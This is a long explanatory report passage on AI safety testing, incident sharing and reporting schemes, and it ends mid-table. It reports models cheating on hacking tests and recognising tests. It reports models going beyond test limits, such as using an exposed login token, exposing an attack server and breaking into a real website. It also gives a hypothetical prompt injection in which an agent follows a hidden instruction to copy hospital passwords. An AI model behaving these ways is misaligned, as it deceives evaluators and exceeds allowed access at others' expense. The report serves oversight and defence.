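Anthropic gave the US and UK governments early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that try to catch attempts to get dangerous help from a model. The governments' institutes tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could mislead an early filter with false statements inside a request, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another attack exposed a more general fault, so Anthropic redesigned the structure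 of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

The companies wrote these accounts and chose the examples, so they may have left out failures. But the government bodies did not disown the accounts, and NIST credits the US centre's research with "concrete security improvements" and directs readers to the companies' posts. The accounts are stronger evidence than a compliance score because each links a specific weakness to a specific repair, and UK AISI's testers tried again after the repairs. OpenAI probably would not have fixed the flaws without this testing, although another tester might have found them later.

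### How access changed in late 2026

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. The institute relies on companies being willing to cooperate, and in September 2026 it learned that American companies' willingness depends partly on the US government.

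That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had finished their own review. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without British pre-release testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

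The administration reversed its request after 17 days. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was more cautious about how long the arrangement would last, because Britain relied on "someone else's technology".

The administration has renamed the American centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, describes the centre as having no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

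Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Either could happen, but outsiders cannot easily tell which when the centre publishes nothing.

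The White House has been just as secretive about a separate scheme for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and officials finished it in early August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the scheme is voluntary. The White House did not disclose the document setting out the scheme, the measures it would use or when testing would begin, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not published the document on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

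Evaluators have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them and a criminal could learn from them. These reasons do not apply to the names of the companies taking part, the kinds of access they give or the score that would cause concern. Outsiders need those facts to judge how demanding a test is.

### Getting the same answer in different countries

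If each government tests models in its own way, a developer could get a different verdict on the same model from each one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tries to prevent this. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have run three joint exercises.

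| Exercise | Who ran it | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore | General knowledge, invented facts and multilingual ability in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, with six other members | Whether two open-weight models followed safety rules in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same three leaders and other members | Whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks |

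The ten languages in the second exercise were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy. People and an AI model then graded the answers. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader's reliability also varied.

This makes it risky to compare results across languages directly. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 12% of prompts in both English and Telugu. If the AI grader detects nearly all of them in English but only half in Telugu, the model will appear about twice as safe in Telugu. A poor translation could also make the model look safer than it is, by making a dangerous request too confusing to answer. Human graders who speak the language can catch these errors, but they cost more and may disagree about what counts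 as unsafe.

Agents are even harder to compare. A chatbot gives one answer to a question, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, use several tools and succeed only on its fourth attempt. If one institute allows 20 steps and another allows 100, they may reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The third exercise therefore focused on how to run such tests, not on ranking models. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

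UK AISI does not list the United States among the participants in the July 2025 exercise, but the country stayed in the network. In December 2025 the US centre hosted members and industry representatives in San Diego to discuss automated testing (NIST, 2026). The network has since published a best-practice document, which UK AISI (2026) describes as part of the members' shared work on evaluation.

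The exercises have shown which details institutes need to agree on, and that agreeing on the questions alone is not enough. They have had less opportunity to change what developers do. The models in the first two exercises were already public, so the results could not have delayed their release, and members do not have to follow the network's advice.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

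In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its own models so that the safeguards would not interfere with the tests, and both published their results in August.

Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall" (quoted in FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances*). Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but that o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting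 jailbreaks.

In OpenAI's tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models declined far less often and made more mistakes. Which is safer depends on how heavily wrong answers count against correct ones. For example, one model might decline 70 of 100 hard questions about medicines, answer 25 correctly and get five wrong, while another declines ten, answers 50 correctly and gets 40 wrong. The second gives twice as many correct answers but eight times as many wrong ones. A patient might much prefer the first model, while a pharmacist who checks every answer might prefer the second.

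Anthropic's favorable verdict on o3 and o4-mini is persuasive because the company had a commercial reason to criticize them. Praise from a partner that hopes to keep its access would be less persuasive. However, each company used tests it had built itself and may have trained its own models to avoid the failures those tests detect, which could make a rival's models look worse than they are. The companies also tested different things, so readers cannot combine the two sets of results into one ranking.

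Timing also limited the exercise, because the companies tested models that customers already used. By the time they published, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. The exercise could help both companies improve later models, but it could not stop a launch. In September 2026 Elon Musk went further and called for the leading American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test each other's models before release.

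### Who sets the terms

Critics of voluntary testing object that developers decide who tests their models and what the testers see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" when verifiable evidence is possible. The conflict of interest that Desai described among auditors also applies to testers, since a developer can choose a different tester next time.

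Developers reply that testers learn more through cooperation than they would through confrontation. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government institutes material that no outside attacker would have, and both companies found that this access helped testers uncover more weaknesses. A law could compel a company to hand over a model, but it might be harder to compel engineers to explain, week after week, how the defences work. This is a good argument for friendly relations between testers and engineers, but a weaker one for letting developers decide whether to allow testing, since bank examiners also work closely with banks that cannot turn them away.

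Testers also complain that they get too little time, and developers largely agree. OpenAI considers continuing collaboration more valuable than a single test before launch, and Anthropic reports that longer projects let outside teams find more complex weaknesses. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. Evaluators with this access could study a model for months before launch and see whether the company follows its own rules, but the company could still withdraw their access.

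According to Stan, six companies have promised under the White House accord to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors may face the same difficulty.

### Models that recognise or cheat on tests

A model might behave better than usual during a test if it recognizes the test. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

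Models can also distort results by cheating. A model that finds the answer this way gets credit for a skill it may not have, unless somebody reads the record of what it did. In an analysis of hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model tried to cheat in some of its attempts, and that more capable models did not do so more often. One model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt triggered an alarm and did no damage, but UK AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker security.

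One remedy is to make tests more realistic, and so harder for models to recognise as tests, but realism has its own dangers. On 25 July 2026 UK AISI began a hacking test on simulated networks and gave the models live internet access, as a real attacker would have. The instructions named the networks the models could attack but did not specify how the models could use the rest of the internet. The institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits.

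Two of these involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 2026). In one, the model used a login token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August.

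Irregular had a worse accident in the same month. It told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The fictional target of one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that website. Irregular paused its tests and notified the affected parties.

OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on internet access, isolation, passwords, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Protocols for testing dangerous abilities therefore need an eighth item, containment. This conflicts with the other items, because a tightly sealed test is safer to run but easier for a model to recognise as a test, and it may not show what the model could do with ordinary tools.

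### Results that do not bind

A bad test result need not stop a release. Ee and O'Brien raised this objection about the 2023 pledges, and it is the hardest to answer. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about a failed test, a duty to fix the fault and clear responsibility for fixing it.

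The 2025 repairs show that companies sometimes change their behaviour without a legal duty. But those repairs were fairly easy. OpenAI could fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day and keep selling it, so protecting users did not conflict with its commercial interests. A flaw that could be fixed only by delaying a flagship model for six months would be a much harder test, and there is no public case of a company accepting such a delay because an outside evaluator asked.

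OpenAI now supports a bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Under the bill, developers could no longer refuse testing. Whether it would also restrict their release decisions depends on what it requires after a bad result.

### Simulating the effects of secret tests

Dave, Truong and colleagues (October 2026) used a computer simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* to examine whether keeping questions secret makes test scores more useful to customers.

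The imaginary market has six developers, 13 benchmarks (standard tests with published scores), 51 groups of customers, four kinds of funder, a regulator and the news media. Every model has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark gives the areas different weights, and a model's score is the weighted sum of its abilities plus random error. Developers cannot see the weights, but they can guess them from past scores and invest accordingly. Customers use the scores to help choose a model, but their satisfaction depends on its real abilities in the areas they need.

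The simulation runs for 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, language models choose the actions of the developers, funders and regulator, and in others those actions follow simple rules. The researchers measure the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matches best. A wide positive gap means those customers get less than the score would lead them to expect.

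When the evaluator made all the benchmarks private, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With simple rules, it shrank on nine. The reason is an assumption that private questions reward a slightly different mix of abilities from public ones.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can backfire. Suppose a model scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. A public medical test weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, so the model scores 60.5. The private version weights them at 0.45 and 0.55, so the same model scores 66.5.

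Change in score = 50 × (0.45 − 0.65) + 80 × (0.55 − 0.35) = −10 + 16 = +6

The model now scores 66.5, although it has not improved. If doctors, who mostly need knowledge, rate its real usefulness at 56, the gap between its score and their rating has grown from 4.5 to 10.5 points. When the researchers gave private tests the same weights as public ones, this consistent pattern disappeared.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' choices, including the benchmark weights, which they set by hand. When they measured the gap against only the customers who care most about safety, it switched between shrinking and widening on four of the 13 benchmarks. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with simple rules. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and do not claim that it predicts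 any real market.

The simulation also leaves out the tests companies use to make release decisions, and the researchers suggest audits of voluntary commitments only for later work. It therefore provides no evidence on whether government testing agreements succeed. Its practical lesson is that an evaluator who replaces public questions with secret ones should check that the new questions measure the same abilities. Otherwise, an apparent improvement may come from the test.

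### A standards body modelled on financial self-regulation

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a US-led standards body that would test frontier models. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and fines violators. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

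A shared body could solve several of the problems that separate agreements have. It could set one protocol for all its members, so results would be comparable. If every member paid into a common fund, no evaluator would depend on a single developer for its next contract. The body could also pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, which a government centre with $10 million a year may struggle to do.

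A voluntary version of FINRA would lack compulsory membership and a government overseer. Brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A firm that FINRA expels can lose its business, but an AI developer that left a voluntary standards body after failing a test could go on selling the same model. Without a government overseer, nobody could make the members adopt stricter rules either.

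Congress could make membership compulsory, but it could not easily extend the rule to laboratories abroad. Rubio-Licht expects Chinese developers to be hard to persuade, and an American developer facing a six-month delay could point to Chinese rivals that face none.

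## Confidential sharing of threats and incidents between companies

A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) observed that many independent researchers report a flaw to only one company or to nobody, partly because no system exists for passing reports on to everyone affected. It proposed a coordination centre that would send each report to all the companies it concerned.

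A March 2025 agreement allows members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of frontier AI developers, to warn one another in confidence about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. In August 2026 a different group of companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents.

### What the Forum's members may share

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information, and it took 20 months to produce an information-sharing agreement. Lawyers and technical experts from the member companies spent about a year settling its scope and the legal protection the companies needed. All the members signed. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information.

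| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | A jailbreak that works on several models |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | The methods of a group that is trying to steal model weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Test results showing that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks |

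A company that finds something in one of these categories can share it with other members through legal and technical systems the Forum built for this purpose. The Forum's public descriptions do not explain who decides whether a finding qualifies, whether it goes to all five other members or only some, or how soon the company should send it.

The rules on how recipients may use the information are clearer. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including repairing safeguards, designing safety tests, detecting attacks and planning for incidents. A company may also use a warning to create training data that closes a known safety gap. All nine uses must serve safety or security.

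The Forum does not list forbidden subjects, but the agreement covers only the three categories, which would exclude prices, customers and ordinary product plans. The Forum also reports that its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

Capabilities of concern are the hardest category to keep separate from commercial secrets. Rivals who receive a warning about an unreleased model's hacking ability also learn how far the developer's research has progressed, and in Ding's model this can prompt them to speed up. The Forum's rules forbid a recipient to use the warning for that purpose, but the recipient's managers will still know what they read, and outsiders could not easily tell why they moved a launch date.

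Control incidents also fit the categories awkwardly, because the "threats" category concerns people who attack models, not agents that misbehave on their own. A company could still share such an incident as evidence of "model autonomy", which the Forum counts as a capability of concern.

### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. For instance, a question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. In May the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across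 member firms".

Outsiders cannot verify any of this. The Forum has not said how many warnings its members sent, whether all six sent any, how quickly they sent them or which faults anyone fixed. Its statements would be true whether members had exchanged hundreds of jailbreaks or two companies had sent a handful each. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of government testing in 2025 were much more informative, because they described particular weaknesses and what the companies did about them.

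The Forum could publish useful figures without helping attackers, because nobody could reconstruct a jailbreak from summary counts. For example, it might report that five members shared 40 jailbreaks in a year, that 25 of those jailbreaks worked on at least one other member's model, and that the affected companies fixed 22 of the 25 within a month.

The agreement has probably led to some sharing that would not have happened otherwise. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped bring Anthropic's publications on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse to the attention of researchers at other members, but the two companies had chosen to publish that material anyway. A company would seldom want to publish a collection of working jailbreaks, and a private channel lets it share one with other members. However, the companies might have exchanged some of this material informally without the agreement,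 and there are no public records from before it to compare with.

In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and to open more channels, including some with governments. In May it still described the exchange as a pilot among its six members. Developers outside the group, such as xAI and Mistral AI, therefore had no right to receive the warnings.

### What companies would report to SAFE

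SAFE is a project of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched in late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, presented the draft proposal for public comment in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to write the proposal, which covers incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

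SAFE's membership would be much broader than the Forum's. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), it would be open to AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers, and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

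- got into or exploited another organisation's system without permission
- breached confidential information
- went on probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no authority to do so

They would also report certain near misses. In each case they would preserve detailed evidence, including the prompts, the agent's actions, the tools it used and the permissions it held. An executive at Nvidia compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder.

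The SAFE draft would require a company to report an event even if the agent, or the people running it, believed that the target was only a simulation. The mistake that led a model to break into a real website during Irregular's test in July would therefore not exempt anyone from reporting the incident, though it would help to explain it.

Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data and four business days to send SAFE a confidential report. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90.

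SAFE's analysts would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. They might publish a test that other companies could run on their own agents, or a rule for detecting a particular kind of attack. Either would be more useful to a small company than a general warning that agents can misbehave.

The public stage is weaker than the 30-day deadline suggests. Members would publish only "when appropriate", and "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Serious incidents are the most likely to lead to lawsuits or investigations, so companies could most easily justify withholding the reports that the public has most reason to want. The published accounts of the draft mention no penalty for missing a deadline, and the Linux Foundation presents SAFE as a way to learn from failures, not to enforce rules.

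In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still listed SAFE as a request for comments. There is no public sign that it has since begun collecting reports. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped write the draft.

The alliance also lacks some of the companies that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at its launch (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). OpenAI would have had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach to SAFE, although Hugging Face could have reported it as the victim.

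### One near miss under both schemes

Suppose a developer belongs to both schemes and SAFE is operating. On Monday 1 March 2027, one of the developer's AI agents is repairing software for a hospital group. The agent opens a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to copy the hospitals' passwords to an outside server. The agent follows the instruction, but a network filter blocks the transfer. The developer's engineers then find that the same instruction works on models from two rival companies.

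The event fits the Forum's first category because it exposes a flaw that attackers could exploit. We assume that it is also a near miss that SAFE members would have to report, and that the deadlines run from the day of the event.

| Who might learn of it | Through the Forum | Through SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital group | No route | As soon as possible |
| The other Forum members | Whenever the developer chooses to warn them | Later, from SAFE's advice or a public report |
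| SAFE's analysts | No route | By Friday 5 March |
| Developers outside both schemes | No route | Around 31 March, if the developer publishes a report |
| The public | Only if somebody chooses to publish | Around 31 March, if the developer publishes a report |

The Forum could help the two rivals sooner than SAFE, which might not issue any advice until its analysts had seen the same failure at several companies. If the developer warned the rivals through the Forum on 1 March, they could start work that afternoon. However, the developer could wait until June to use the Forum, or never use it, without breaking any published deadline.

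SAFE would be more useful to the hospital group, which might want to change its passwords and check whether other agents had opened the same page. Because no data escaped, the 72-hour deadline for telling customers would not apply. The group would still count as an affected organisation if SAFE interpreted the term broadly. If SAFE counted only organisations that had suffered harm, the group might have to wait for the public report or never hear of the attack.

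The developer could reduce these delays by using both schemes. It could send the hidden instruction to its rivals through the Forum on the first day, warn the hospitals directly, and publish a general description once the rivals had fixed their models. These steps would not replace a report to a government agency, which has its own rules.

### The price of confidentiality

Confidentiality makes it cheaper for a company to admit a failure. In an earlier example, a public report saved nine other developers $1 million each but cost the reporting company $3 million. Suppose a confidential report costs only $200,000, mostly in legal advice, but reaches just five of the nine. The industry's net gain is $4.8 million, compared with $6 million from a public report. But a company that would lose $3 million by reporting publicly will probably tell nobody, so the industry is still better off with the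 confidential report.

In this example, the reporting company loses $200,000 unless the others send useful warnings in return. If each of the five sends a warning of equal value, the reporting company gains $5 million. But it would receive those warnings even if it sent none, unless the group shared information only with contributors, as Kolt and colleagues proposed. The Forum has not said whether it has such a rule.

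Secrecy about an attack that still works also protects the public. If a company published a jailbreak as soon as it found one, criminals could use it before developers fixed their models. This is a strong argument for keeping the details secret for a few weeks, but it does not justify permanently hiding that the attack happened or that it exposed a common weakness.

Secrecy costs each of the four developers outside the group the $1 million that a public warning would have saved it. Customers, such as a hospital choosing between two AI agents, cannot tell which agent has had more near misses if only the developers know about them. Researchers cannot count the failures or check whether repairs worked.

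The Forum wants to keep its exchange separate from government reporting. Its May brief recommends that sharing information should not accidentally trigger a duty to report to regulators, because companies would then share less. They probably would, but the separation also means that six companies could know about a pattern of failures while the authorities did not, unless some other rule required a report. The Forum could ease this problem by giving regulators regular summaries that do not name the companies involved.

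SAFE promises a confidential first stage, but it cannot guarantee that the evidence will stay confidential. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that the records a company preserves for SAFE could help someone who sues that company. Under the SAFE draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". Pilots who report mistakes to NASA's aviation scheme get protection from some penalties, but companies reporting to SAFE would get none.

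TinyFish is right that this could discourage honest reports, but the new risk comes mainly from the written report, in which a company's engineers might admit what they did wrong. The raw records add less risk because a company that expects to be sued in an American court generally has to keep relevant evidence whether or not it belongs to SAFE. A safe harbour could limit the use of the report in court while leaving the underlying records available to victims, so that a hospital that had lost patient data could still prove its case.

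### Competition law

Competing companies also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. Exchanging information can help them reach or maintain such an agreement. For example, if three airlines tell one another next month's fares, they may find it easier to keep fares high without promising to do so.

American companies have little official guidance on what they may share. The Biden administration withdrew the long-standing guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of its term. On 23 February 2026 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on possible new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that companies must meanwhile judge each exchange separately, with no clear safe harbour.

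The usual precautions for sharing data also work poorly for safety warnings. Companies have traditionally reduced their legal risk by sharing data that is at least three months old and combined so that nobody can identify an individual business. Mayer Brown notes that officials now doubt whether these precautions are enough. Even if they are, three-month-old aggregate data on jailbreaks would be almost useless to an engineer, who needs to know exactly which attacks work now.

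What companies share matters as much as how old the information is. If one developer tells another about a jailbreak and both fix their models, it is hard to see how customers lose. If the first developer also says that its next model will launch in May, it has given a rival commercial information that the fix did not require. If the two then agree not to launch before July, they have directly limited competition, even if their motive was safety.

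A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 concerns an alleged agreement of this last kind. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He argued that even "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all responded favourably the same day.

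Four paying AI subscribers, who want to represent subscribers across the country, sued the companies, claiming that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they object to rivals deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They do not challenge the Forum's agreement, and a ruling against a joint slowdown would not by itself make it illegal to warn a competitor about a security flaw.

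Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", whether or not it took part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start working on giving people confidence in its safety.

The Forum's experience supports Altman on technical warnings, since its members had been exchanging them for well over a year without a waiver. It also supports a weaker version of Amodei's point. The long negotiations before the agreement suggest that legal uncertainty slowed the companies down, though they also had to settle trade secrets and technical details. A smaller developer without a large legal department might decide not to share. Agreeing with competitors to delay models would carry far more legal risk than sharing a jailbreak with a rival, and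 the Forum's record provides no evidence that companies could safely agree to such a delay without a waiver.

Opponents fear that companies would use an exemption to protect themselves from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a "ruse" and suggested other ways to organise safety talks. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

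Official guidance would be a more modest remedy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Antitrust* page considers whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies. The agencies could, for instance, confirm that companies may exchange working jailbreaks, fixes and descriptions of incidents, provided they leave out prices and launch dates and each company decides for itself when to release a model.

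## Public AI incident databases and the OECD reporting format

Researchers, journalists and officials can search two free public collections of AI incidents, though most of them never see the warnings that developers exchange in confidence. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on public submissions and human editors. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan the news. An event can enter either collection without the developer's cooperation, but only if somebody makes it public.

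### From a news story to a database entry

Anyone can submit a report, such as a news article or an official notice, to the AI Incident Database. An editor decides whether it describes harm or near harm from an AI system in use. Each accepted event gets a number, and later reports about it go under the same number. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports by October 2025.

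Editors therefore have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. Two delivery robots from different companies crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, and each crash has its own number. Waymo robotaxis that drove into closed construction zones in Arizona and California share a single number. A Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims, which the database added later, also has just one number. These choices are sensible, but they mean that a single incident can be as small as one robot crash or as large as a scam with thousands of alleged victims.

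The OECD finds and classifies AI incidents and hazards automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its supplier, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI software then summarises each event, labels it as an incident or a hazard, and gives reasons that readers can check.

The grouping sometimes fails. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, the monitor listed the event twice. It classed both entries as hazards, although nothing had gone wrong. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 12 to 14 September, eight were classed as hazards. All eight concerned warnings, proposals, a theoretical study or worries about a new product, and one of them covered a speech by China's minister of state security.

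This helps to explain why the OECD's collection is nearly ten times the size of the other.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects entries | Human editors | Software |
| What qualifies | Harm or near harm | Harm, or a plausible risk of it |
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1828 by mid-November 2026 | About 17,600 entries by mid-September 2026 |
| Earlier growth | 101 new incidents in August to October 2025 | About 2,700 entries in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025 |
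| Latest growth | 148 new incidents in May to July 2026, then about 210 by mid-November | More than 4,600 entries in January to August 2026 |

The 2025 figure for the AI Incident Database comes from Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*. The yearly figures for the OECD monitor come from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which warns that an increase in records does not necessarily mean an increase in incidents.

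### The OECD's 29 questions

If every country designs its own incident form, the results are hard to combine. The OECD published a common format in February 2025 to prevent this. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues that countries should agree on a common format before they build their reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be expensive. The format suits both voluntary and compulsory reporting, and a developer, an official, a user or a victim can fill it in. It is separate from the G7 transparency questionnaire, which covers a company's general practices.

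Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the two incident collections and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others. Seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the event
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- the severity
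- the type of harm

The OECD reporting format makes the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it optional. This keeps the form short for members of the public, who may not know which company's software rejected their loan application. It also makes duplicate reports harder to find, since two people could each submit a complete form about the same crash without entering a date or naming the vehicle. The OECD lets countries make more questions mandatory, and the date and the system's name would be sensible first choices.

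In an incident, an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm, while in a hazard it "could plausibly lead" to the same kinds of harm. The severity question has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster.

Near misses, such as the hospital records that a pharmacist restored in time, count as hazards under this definition. A continuing danger can also be a hazard. For example, a chatbot that sometimes recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine is a hazard even before any patient uses it.

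The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* describes the format as active and non-binding. The clearest sign of adoption is that entries in the OECD's own monitor use several of the format's categories, such as harm type, affected group and level of autonomy. Perset and colleagues also planned to let the public submit incidents to the monitor in this format. Examples of governments using it are harder to find. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference was still recommending that countries draw on the format to connect their reporting systems, which suggests it was not yet in general use.

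### A bus crash in Toyooka

On 9 November 2026, the Japanese city of Toyooka began carrying passengers on an autonomous bus. At 11:31 that morning the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt, and the city suspended the service. The AI Incident Database reproduces the city's notice as a report on incident 1825. The table uses the notice and the database's title to answer some of the OECD's questions.

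| OECD question | Mandatory | Answer |
|---|---|---|
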